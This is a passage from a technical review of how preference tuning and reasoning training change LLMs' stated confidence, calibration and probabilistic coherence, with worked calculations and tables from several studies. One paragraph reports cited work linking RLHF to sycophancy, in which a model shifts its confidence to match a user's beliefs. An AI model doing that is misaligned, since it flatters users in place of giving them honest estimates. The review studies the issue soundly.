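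All five models had already been tuned, so these results do not show how tuning changes stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two instruction-tuned models and their preference-tuned versions to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference tuning and were mostly near the top afterwards, both for the model trained with RLHF and for the one trained with DPO.

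Leng and colleagues trace this to the reward models. They took pairs of replies that raters had ranked and added a random confidence score to the end of each reply. When they attached a high score (7 to 10) and a low score (0 to 3) to copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently gave the copy with the high score a higher reward, whether raters had chosen or rejected that reply. When the rejected reply got the high score and the chosen reply the low one, the reward models ranked the rejected reply first much more often than before. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably learned this bias from other features of the replies that raters liked.

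Even a slight bias can have a large effect when β is small. Suppose the reward is 0.2 higher for a confidence of 9 than for a confidence of 3, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the odds of writing 9 instead of 3 by e², or about 7.4, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are more mixed. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets, each with and without written reasoning. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

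The improvement for Llama3-8B came from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding its accuracy to the error therefore gives an estimate of its average confidence. Each pair of figures in the table gives the value before RLHF, then the value after.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
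|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics, with reasoning | 54.8% and 73.9% | 0.437 and 0.257 | 98.5% and 99.6% |
| SciQ, direct answers | 87.3% and 91.1% | 0.093 and 0.068 | 96.6% and 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, direct answers | 71.8% and 76.4% | 0.208 and 0.173 | 92.6% and 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA, direct answers | 41.1% and 46.5% | 0.461 and 0.425 | 87.3% and 89.0% |

On this estimate, average confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, but accuracy usually rose by more, so the gap between them shrank.

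The training prompts in that run never asked for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues repeated the run with the same reward model, but included such requests in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama3-8B's estimated average confidence then exceeded 99% on direct answers to SciQ and CommonsenseQA. Its confidence also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one was 0.50 on SciQ and 0.51 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 after ordinary RLHF. Guessing would give 0.5. This is the clearest evidence that the reward bias can cause overconfidence, because the reward model acted directly on the confidence scores. Leng and colleagues also trained with corrected rewards, one of several attempts to reward calibration itself.

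### What sharpening does to coherence

None of these experiments tests whether models follow the rules of probability, but we can calculate how uniform sharpening would affect coherence. In a constructed example, a coherent forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and splits it into two cases that can't both be true, with 0.35 each. Sharpening then doubles every log-odds, which turns a probability p into p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

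| Rule | Before sharpening | After sharpening | Still holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 | 0.845 + 0.155 = 1 | Yes |
| "A and B" no more probable than A | 0.35 is below 0.7 | 0.225 is below 0.845 | Yes |
| Additivity | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 | 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45, but the whole gets 0.845 | No |
| Conjunction as a product | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.845 × 0.5 = 0.42, but the conjunction gets 0.225 | No |
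| Total probability | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.988 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, but the direct answer is 0.845 | No |

The complement rule still holds because a claim and its negation have opposite log-odds, and doubling both keeps them opposite. The conjunction's probability stays below A's because sharpening keeps probabilities in order. Additivity fails because sharpening pushes the probability of the whole towards 1 and that of each half towards 0. A bettor could exploit the three answers in the additivity row for a sure profit of 0.13 per unit staked.

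A study would therefore miss the damage if it checked only negations or conjunction errors, or only compared the options within one multiple-choice question. If the options have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the same sharpening gives 0.366, 0.366 and 0.269, which still sum to 1 apart from rounding. The conflict appears only with a separate yes/no question about whether one of the first two options is right. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.845, while its multiple-choice probabilities imply 0.73.

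The Bayesian coherence coefficient of Imran and colleagues could also miss it. Doubling the log-odds of a very small probability nearly squares the probability, so when all the probabilities involved are small, the expected and observed updates both roughly double. Their correlation and the slope relating them would hardly change.

Sharpening can also make a model more coherent if its probabilities were too moderate. The forecaster in the Bayesian sampler example reported 0.25 for each half but only 0.417 for the whole. Multiplying the log-odds by about 1.28 changes these to 0.197 and 0.394, so the halves add up to the whole. If the probabilities were already coherent, sharpening would make the halves add up to less than the whole. Zhu and Griffiths found that the parts added up to more than the whole in the stated probabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which are preference-tuned. Either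 the sharpening of token probabilities did not carry over to the stated probabilities, or something else outweighed it.

The temperature repair has similar limits. A temperature that exactly reverses uniform sharpening restores the starting model's coherence but cannot correct any incoherence it already had. Adjusting a coherent model's probabilities to improve calibration can even make them incoherent, because a fixed rule applied to each probability keeps every coherent set coherent only if it leaves all probabilities unchanged.

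### Rewards for agreement

If a reward favours "yes" regardless of the question, tuning breaks different rules. Suppose the reward is 0.5 higher for "yes" than for "no" and β is 0.5, so tuning adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. A claim and its negation that started at 0.7 and 0.3 then rise to 0.86 and 0.54, which sum to 1.40 instead of the 1 that the complement rule requires. The conjunction is still less probable than A.

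A lean towards "yes" makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1 across many questions, while uniform sharpening leaves the sum at 1. The signed complement gap that Li and colleagues use could therefore help to distinguish these two kinds of damage, if researchers measured it in the same model before and after tuning.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work linking RLHF to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs. This can be coherent, because a user's opinion can be evidence about the answer. They also cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. That is harder to defend, because the answer is equally likely to be true in both cases, unless its source is evidence of its reliability.

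### Paraphrases before and after tuning

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested how much paraphrasing a question changes the answers of the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 1,000 questions each from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets and sampled 12 answers per question, divided equally among several paraphrases.

They converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and calculated how much of the total variation came from differences between paraphrases. Even a model that is insensitive to wording would show some of these differences by chance, because each paraphrase has only a few answers. The table therefore includes the share that Cox and colleagues expect from such a model. The base model's figure comes first in each pair.

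| Paraphrases and answers to each | Expected share | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% and 38.0% | 25.5% and 32.1% |
| 3 and 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% and 40.7% | 32.0% and 36.5% |
| 4 and 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% and 46.3% | 40.3% and 43.9% |
| 6 and 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% and 53.5% | 53.4% and 54.6% |

The chat model was more sensitive to wording in all eight comparisons. Cox and colleagues suggest that training after the base stage made it overfit to particular phrasings.

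Part of the difference may come from the formula. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues add a tiny constant to the variation between paraphrases and twice that constant to the total. If all 12 answers are the same, the share is then 50%, even though the wording had no effect. Sharpening makes identical answers more common, so if the figures are averages over questions, sharpening would pull the chat model's share towards 50%. The difference between the models does shrink as the shares approach 50%, from 6.6 to 1.2 percentage points on Natural Questions. But with six paraphrases both shares are above 50%, so the pull would lower the chat model's share. That share is still the higher of the two, so the formula can't explain the whole difference.

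Sharpening could also increase sensitivity to wording without overfitting. Suppose a base model gives an answer probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Doubling the log-odds moves these to 0.60 and 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.20. Near certainty, the gap shrinks. The same doubling moves 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.997 and 0.988, which reduces the gap from 0.05 to about 0.01. The effect of tuning on a paraphrase test therefore depends on how many of its questions the model is uncertain about.

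Combining answers to several wordings of a question reversed part of the decline caused by tuning. Cox and colleagues measured how well the variation among a model's answers separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They call this calibration, but it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. When all 12 answers were to one wording, the base model scored 87.5 on TriviaQA and the chat model 79.2. With two answers to each of six paraphrases, the chat model rose to 83.6, while the base model barely changed, at 88.1. On Natural Questions, the chat model rose from 68.1 to 73.1, while the base model stayed at about 78.

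## Reasoning training and calibration

Reasoning training rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer, so a rater's preference for confident replies cannot influence the reward. But the reward does nothing to keep the model uncertain either. Reasoning models are overconfident in most measurements, although training often lowers their calibration error by making them right more often.

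### Why rewarding right answers favours certainty

Suppose a type of question has three plausible answers, which are right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each question may have only one right answer, but the model can't tell these questions apart, and the first answer is right for half of them. If the model gives the three answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

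0.5q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.2q₃.

This expression is linear in the probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from the third answer to the first adds 0.03 to the reward, however much probability the first answer already has. The reward is therefore highest when the first answer has all the probability. The table compares this reward with the penalty that training on text prediction minimizes.

| Probabilities the model gives | Expected reward for right answers | Average text-prediction penalty |
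|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.455 | 1.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | infinite |

Text prediction favours the calibrated probabilities in the top row, while the correctness reward favours the bottom row, where the model puts all its probability on an answer that is right half the time, so its calibration error is 0.5. The model maximises this reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right, however small its lead. If the three answers were right with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the reward would still be highest when the model always gave the first.

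A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in preference tuning, would keep the model from becoming certain. If the model starts from the calibrated probabilities and β is 0.1, the optimum gives the first answer a probability of 0.91. But some developers omit this penalty from reasoning training, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did in their experiments for *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

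This argument applies to token probabilities and to the share of repeated runs that give a particular answer. Stated probabilities don't affect the reward, so the reward encourages neither honesty nor exaggeration in them. Training can still change them as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the stated probabilities.

### How GRPO makes predictions overconfident

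A reward that depends on the stated probability can favour calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested such a reward on inherently random outcomes. The model states a probability p̂ that an event will happen, and its reward is log p̂ if the event happens and log(1 − p̂) if it does not. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability.

The study compared three reinforcement learning algorithms. All three make a reply more probable if its reward is above a baseline and less probable if its reward is below it, but they calculate the baseline differently.

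- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the model's other replies to the same question.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of the whole group of replies. It then divides each reply's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step called standard normalization.

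One experiment used a minimal simulated model and 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In the other, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions when any probability above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
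|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, training with ordinary GRPO led to predictions of 0.99, the highest number available, for every category with a true probability above 0.5, and 0.01 for every category below it. The true probabilities were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so those above 0.5 average about 0.75. A prediction of 0.99 is therefore about 0.24 too high on average, which matches the measured error. Accuracy did not fall, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction is.

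To see how normalization causes this, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's group of predictions is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. GRPO scores all three against the same outcome. The middle columns of the table show how far each prediction's reward lies above or below the group average. The last two columns average over the outcomes, weighting "happens" by 0.7 and "does not happen" by 0.3.

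| Prediction | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average without normalization | Average with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Without normalization, training strengthens the correct prediction, 0.7, and weakens the other two. But the rewards vary more when the event does not happen, with a standard deviation of 0.284, than when it does, with 0.118. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the gain. For the prediction of 0.8, a gain of 0.140 becomes 1.19 and a loss of 0.366 becomes 1.29. These are almost the same size, but the gain occurs 70% of the time, so GRPO strengthens 0.8 the most.

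The model then moves towards higher predictions, where the two standard deviations differ even more. A short calculation shows why this does not stop. Suppose the predictions cluster tightly around m, with a standard deviation of s, and the true probability is p. Raising a prediction slightly changes its reward at a rate of 1/m if the event happens and −1/(1 − m) if it does not. The average push is therefore

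p/m − (1 − p)/(1 − m),

which is zero when m = p. The standard deviations of the rewards are about s/m if the event happens and s/(1 − m) if it does not. Dividing by them cancels m and leaves

(p − (1 − p))/s = (2p − 1)/s.

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, whatever the current predictions are, so the predictions keep rising to the top of the range. Normalization therefore makes a reward that favours calibration act like a linear reward.

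The same cancellation occurs if the reward is based on the Brier score, and Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they simulated this. Their own derivation is an approximation for large groups, but the gene experiment produced the same overconfidence with groups of only four.

### Whether overconfidence is built into the reward

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence is a structural result of giving a single correctness reward to a whole written solution. In their analysis, a model receives the most reward when it puts all its probability on one correct solution, unless training also rewards variety. They add that because a network's output changes smoothly as the question changes, while the right answer can change abruptly, the model will remain almost certain on similar questions where its answer is wrong.

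Ma and colleagues' claim about a single solution is too strong, because a model that gives each of two correct solutions half the time also earns the full reward. The weaker claim, that correct solutions must together have all the probability, is enough for the rest of the argument. Certainty about a right answer is not overconfidence, so the conclusion depends on what happens on other questions, and they do not calculate how often a small change in the question makes the answer wrong. The three-answer example supports the conclusion more directly, because there the model can't distinguish the questions at all.

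Ma and colleagues also argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that raise its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. They assume that the model is more confident in its right answers, so making those answers more common raises its average confidence. But they hold accuracy fixed when they calculate the effect on calibration. Accuracy also rises during training, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink.

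A difference in reward explains the apparent conflict between their account and Bereket and Leskovec's results, in which PPO and RLOO also rewarded whole replies but the models stayed calibrated. Under the logarithmic reward, the best answer is the true probability, and only GRPO's normalization changes that. A correctness reward makes certainty the best answer whichever algorithm developers use. With two possible answers, for example, normalization rescales the reward by the same factor whichever answer is right, so removing it would not change which answer training favours.

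Both explanations can therefore be correct, each for a different reward. But rewarding whole replies is not enough to cause overconfidence, because some models trained that way in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments were still calibrated. What the reward measures matters more than whether it applies to the whole reply.

### Calibration before and after training

Four groups have measured models' stated confidence before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on either mathematics or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. The other three groups used Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained further after pretraining. Ma and colleagues trained it on mathematics, as did Wang,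 Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained separate versions on mathematics and code.

The table gives values before and after training. The last column gives the estimated change in average confidence, where average confidence is estimated by adding accuracy to calibration error, the same method used for the preference-tuned models. The estimates are rough because this method assumes that the models are overconfident at every level of confidence.

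| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | Change in average confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% and 63.0% | 0.53 and 0.37 | +7 |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% and 53.9% | 0.40 and 0.46 | +7 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% and 72.9% | 0.39 and 0.26 | +4 |
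| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% and 52.5% | 0.45 and 0.49 | +9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 46.4% and 57.4% | 0.435 and 0.372 | +5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 59.3% and 64.2% | 0.344 and 0.315 | +2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | General reasoning | 45.4% and 43.9% | 0.469 and 0.515 | +3 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 43.9% and 70.6% | 0.472 and 0.199 | −1 |
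| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Code | 45.5% and 49.5% | 0.418 and 0.315 | −6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Code | 45.5% and 58.1% | 0.418 and 0.182 | −11 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Mathematics | 43.9% and 56.4% | 0.472 and 0.335 | −1 |

Calibration error fell in every test on the subject the model had trained on. But in the first three studies, the models also became more confident, and the error fell only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. On other subjects, accuracy rose less or fell, and calibration got worse.

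After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. On the six other datasets, it was wrong 46% of the time, and both scores were 0.46. A model with the same error rates that always reported 100% confidence would get the same scores.

By contrast, Fan and colleagues' models did not become more confident on this estimate, and calibration improved even when a model trained on code answered mathematics questions, or the reverse. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because Ma's and Wang's groups also used Qwen3-8B. One likely factor is that mathematics and code are more alike than mathematics and trivia, and accuracy rose when the models switched between them. This would help explain the lower calibration error, but not why confidence did not rise. The results for code also varied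 between training runs, with an uncertainty of 0.070 on the calibration error of 0.182.

Correctness-only training has no consistent effect on whether a model is more confident when it is right, which does not improve automatically as accuracy rises. The chance that a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.54 to 0.50 in Damani and colleagues' study on HotpotQA, and from 0.61 to 0.53 in Ma and colleagues' study. It barely changed in Wang and colleagues' study on mathematics, from 0.72 to 0.73, but rose from 0.64 to 0.78 in Fan and colleagues' study.

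Ma and colleagues also measured token probabilities. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but a separate measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That measure counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it can't be larger than the calibration error. Several reported values are larger, such as 0.505 against 0.370 for the trained model on a 2024 mathematics competition. The two measures can't both have been calculated with the published formulas, so the reported rise is weak evidence that overconfidence increased.

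### Released reasoning models

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models stated their confidence in their answers on five benchmarks, under four prompts. They typically claimed more than 85% confidence, even when wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini the worst.

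All four models were better calibrated on the benchmarks where they were more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. With only five benchmarks, these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that the models' confidence hardly changed with difficulty. A model whose confidence is always 90% would have a correlation of exactly −1 if its accuracy were 85%, 70% and 40% on three benchmarks, because its calibration errors would be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50.

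Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned before answering. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

The clearest sign of overconfidence came from questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning. This is an effect of longer reasoning, but the study did not compare the models with versions that had no reasoning training.

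### Why findings differ

Damani and colleagues cite a more favourable result from a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that reasoning models can improve their calibration through slow thinking. Correctness-only training often makes models overconfident, but both findings can be true because studies differ in how they measure confidence, what they compare the models with, and how hard the questions are.

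How researchers measure a model's confidence can change the result, even without further training. For Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 0.50, while the token probabilities of its answers scored 0.72. The two measures had almost the same calibration error, at 0.37 and 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer in its reasoning, which makes the final answer's tokens highly probable whether or not the answer is right. Asking the same model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other six datasets.

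Stated confidence also loses information because models use so few different numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three openly available models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by averaging all the numbers a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For their GRPO models, the score for separating right and wrong answers rose from 0.78 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.83 in code. Calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.199 to 0.192 in mathematics and from 0.182 to 0.155 in code.

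The measured effect of reasoning training also depends on the starting model. Mei and colleagues compare the stated confidence of their reasoning models with a published result for GPT-4 before RLHF, which was based on token probabilities. The two results therefore differ in model, training and measure of confidence. A starting model may also be underconfident, like the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on grade-school mathematics with written reasoning. Reasoning training that made such a model's answers more consistent would improve its calibration on easy problems but make it overconfident on harder ones.

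Stronger models can also appear better calibrated because the questions are easier for them. If two models always report the same high confidence, the more accurate one has the lower calibration error, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. That advantage can disappear on a harder benchmark.

Mei and colleagues found this pattern in their own results, with good calibration on the older ARC-Challenge and MMLU benchmarks and poor calibration on newer, harder ones. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these calibration errors may not be representative of current models. A newer model could have a low error on the same benchmarks just because it is more accurate, so testing its calibration would require questions that it still often gets wrong.

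## Coherence of reasoning models

Reasoning could make a model more coherent even if the model stays overconfident, because the model can apply the rules of probability as it writes out its working. But training to reason is only one way reasoning models can differ from other models. They may also write at length about each question and be able to run code.

Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after it. Four groups have done this for calibration, but the main studies of coherence test finished models. Some of these studies switch reasoning or code on and off in a single model. This measures the effect of longer reasoning or code, but it shows little about training, because a model keeps the effects of its training even when it answers immediately.

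### Total probability in seven models

Potash tested seven models from six companies on the rule of total probability. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts in separate calls. Every event had a known true probability, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

In one type of item, the unstated fact is whether a news source is careful. In another, the unstated fact is which of three faults a machine has. A third type uses a claim that is true only if all of its linked parts are true, for example that a company publishes a certain author and that the author writes about certain subjects. Each type has one version that states all the relevant probabilities and another that describes them in words such as "usually".

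The item about the textile plant shows what a model has to calculate. In it, 65% of sources are careful and are right 85% of the time, while the rest are careless and are right 55% of the time. 30% of claims like this one are true. A source with no track record reports that the plant will stay open, a source that was right in all five of its past reports says it will close, and the Vigoum Gazette says it will stay open.

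1. The odds of closure start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.429.
2. The source with no record is right with probability 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.745, so its report multiplies the odds by 0.255/0.745 = 0.342.
3. Five correct reports give the second source a 94% chance of being careful and an 83.3% chance of being right. Its report multiplies the odds by 0.833/0.167, or about 4.98, which brings them to 0.730.
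4. If the Gazette is careful, its report multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.85, which gives a probability of closure of 0.114. If it is careless, the factor is 0.45/0.55 and the probability is 0.374.

The Gazette's past record alone implies a 0.242 chance that it is careful. This rises to 0.258 because its new report favours the more likely outcome, and the overall probability of closure is therefore 0.307. A model that omitted this adjustment but got everything else right would have a residual of only about −0.02.

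The table shows each model's results in log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets. The persistent residual is the part that remains when the wording changes.

| Model | Effort setting | Reasoning tokens per answer | Mean residual | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 400 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.11) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 500 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
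| DeepSeek V4-Pro | High | 16,900 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.21) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | Low | 7,200 | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 4,400 | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.34) | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | High | 6,700 | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.33) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 1,100 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.49) | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The average gap on the probability scale was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Opus and 6.1 for Haiku. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus was not statistically significant, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

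DeepSeek had a low mean residual but a high persistent residual because it was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent residual squares the errors before averaging them, so a few large errors count heavily.

The averages hide a large difference between types of item.

| Item | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus | DeepSeek | Grok | Gemini | GLM | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
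| Faults, numbers stated | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sources, numbers stated | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Faults, described in words | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sources, described in words | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Linked claims, numbers stated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Linked claims, described in words | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

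All seven models were nearly coherent on the fault and source items when the prompt stated every number. A model that calculates every answer correctly is automatically coherent, even if it never compares its answers. When the prompt uses words instead, the model has to supply the numbers. It might treat "almost always correct" as 95% in one call and 85% in another, and its answers would then conflict even if each calculation was correct.

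Most models stayed close to coherent on the verbal fault items, so verbal descriptions are only part of the difficulty. The linked claims were harder, and some models had sizeable residuals on them even when every number was stated. On those items, Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.22 log-odds higher than its other answers implied, which would fit a tendency to overestimate conjunctions. But Gemini's direct answers on the verbal versions were 0.32 too low, so the models do not all share the same bias.

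Potash also included causal items. One gives a table of 300 batteries by production line, charging speed and whether they kept most of their capacity. Of the 196 slow-charged batteries, 132 (67.35%) kept most of their capacity. But most of the 196 came from the older line, where slow-charged batteries did better than those from the other line, so 67.35% overstates the share of all 300 that would keep most of their capacity if charged slowly. Weighting the lines by their shares of the 300 gives 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605. DeepSeek gave every number in this calculation correctly in separate calls, but when Potash asked for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep most of its capacity if charged slowly, it answered 0.6735. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. No other causal residual exceeded 0.01.

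The sample and the differences in reasoning effort limit how much these rankings can show. The mean residuals come from 90 items, only ten of which are fault or source items with stated numbers, so a different mix would change the averages. The persistent residuals come from 57 items, and each wording was asked only once. Each company defines "medium" effort for itself. GLM and DeepSeek have no medium setting and ran at high effort. Potash ran Grok at low effort to save money, but Grok still wrote more reasoning than any model except DeepSeek.

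### Reasoning length

The two models that reasoned least were the most coherent, and DeepSeek, which reasoned about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, came third. Because the models differ in much more than reasoning length, Potash also measured the correlation between reasoning length and residual size across each model's items. These correlations ranged from −0.22 to +0.25, but they are hard to interpret because a difficult item can both lengthen the reasoning and increase the residual.

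Comparing different wordings of the same question removes most of that problem. If longer reasoning helped, the wording that led to the most reasoning should have had the smallest residual. The correlations between reasoning length and residual ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and every model's 95% interval included zero.

This result covers only variation in length at a fixed effort setting. It does not show what happens when a model goes from no reasoning to some, or from low effort to high.

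### Separate and shared conversations

*From Prompts to Posteriors* examines whether models are more coherent when they answer related questions in the same conversation. Researchers at Oxford tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. They used 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of three requirements: the complement rule, the rule for nested events, and equal answers to two wordings of the same event.

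In separate chats, almost every combination of model and requirement produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. For example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of China blockading or quarantining Taiwan by September at 35% and the chance of no blockade or quarantine at 88%.

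When the questions were asked in the same chat, violations became much less common for all three models, falling to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one of 30 for Gemma. The researchers conclude that models can apply the basic rules but lack a lasting shared representation that would keep their answers consistent across separate conversations.

The violation rates probably overstate how serious the incoherence is. Even the smallest difference counts as a violation, and the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 without repeating identical questions to measure random variation. The questions in at least one pair also differ in meaning. One asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal voting, and the other asks whether courts will "strike down" them. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% are coherent, although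 the study lists them as a violation.

A related experiment suggests that models have difficulty keeping even a simple choice consistent unless it appears in the conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a model to pick one of ten numbers secretly and answer yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model which number it had picked. They repeated the test with named things, such as animals. The table shows how often the reported choice changed from one turn to the next.

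| Model | Numbers, without and with reasoning | Named things, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% and 29% | 11% and 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% and 54% | 38% and 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% and 71% | 12% and 33% |

Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often the choice changed, but it reduced the share of number games in which DeepSeek contradicted its visible answers from 81% to 29%. This experiment does not test the rules of probability, and the Claude comparison is less reliable because the reasoning version could not run at a temperature of 0. The results still fit the Oxford researchers' explanation, since a model can check its answers against text in the conversation more easily than against a choice it never wrote down.

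### Bayesian updating with reasoning and code

The Oxford researchers also switched reasoning on and off in two versions of Gemma 4 and in Qwen 3.6. They used two tasks to test how well each model updated its probabilities on new evidence.

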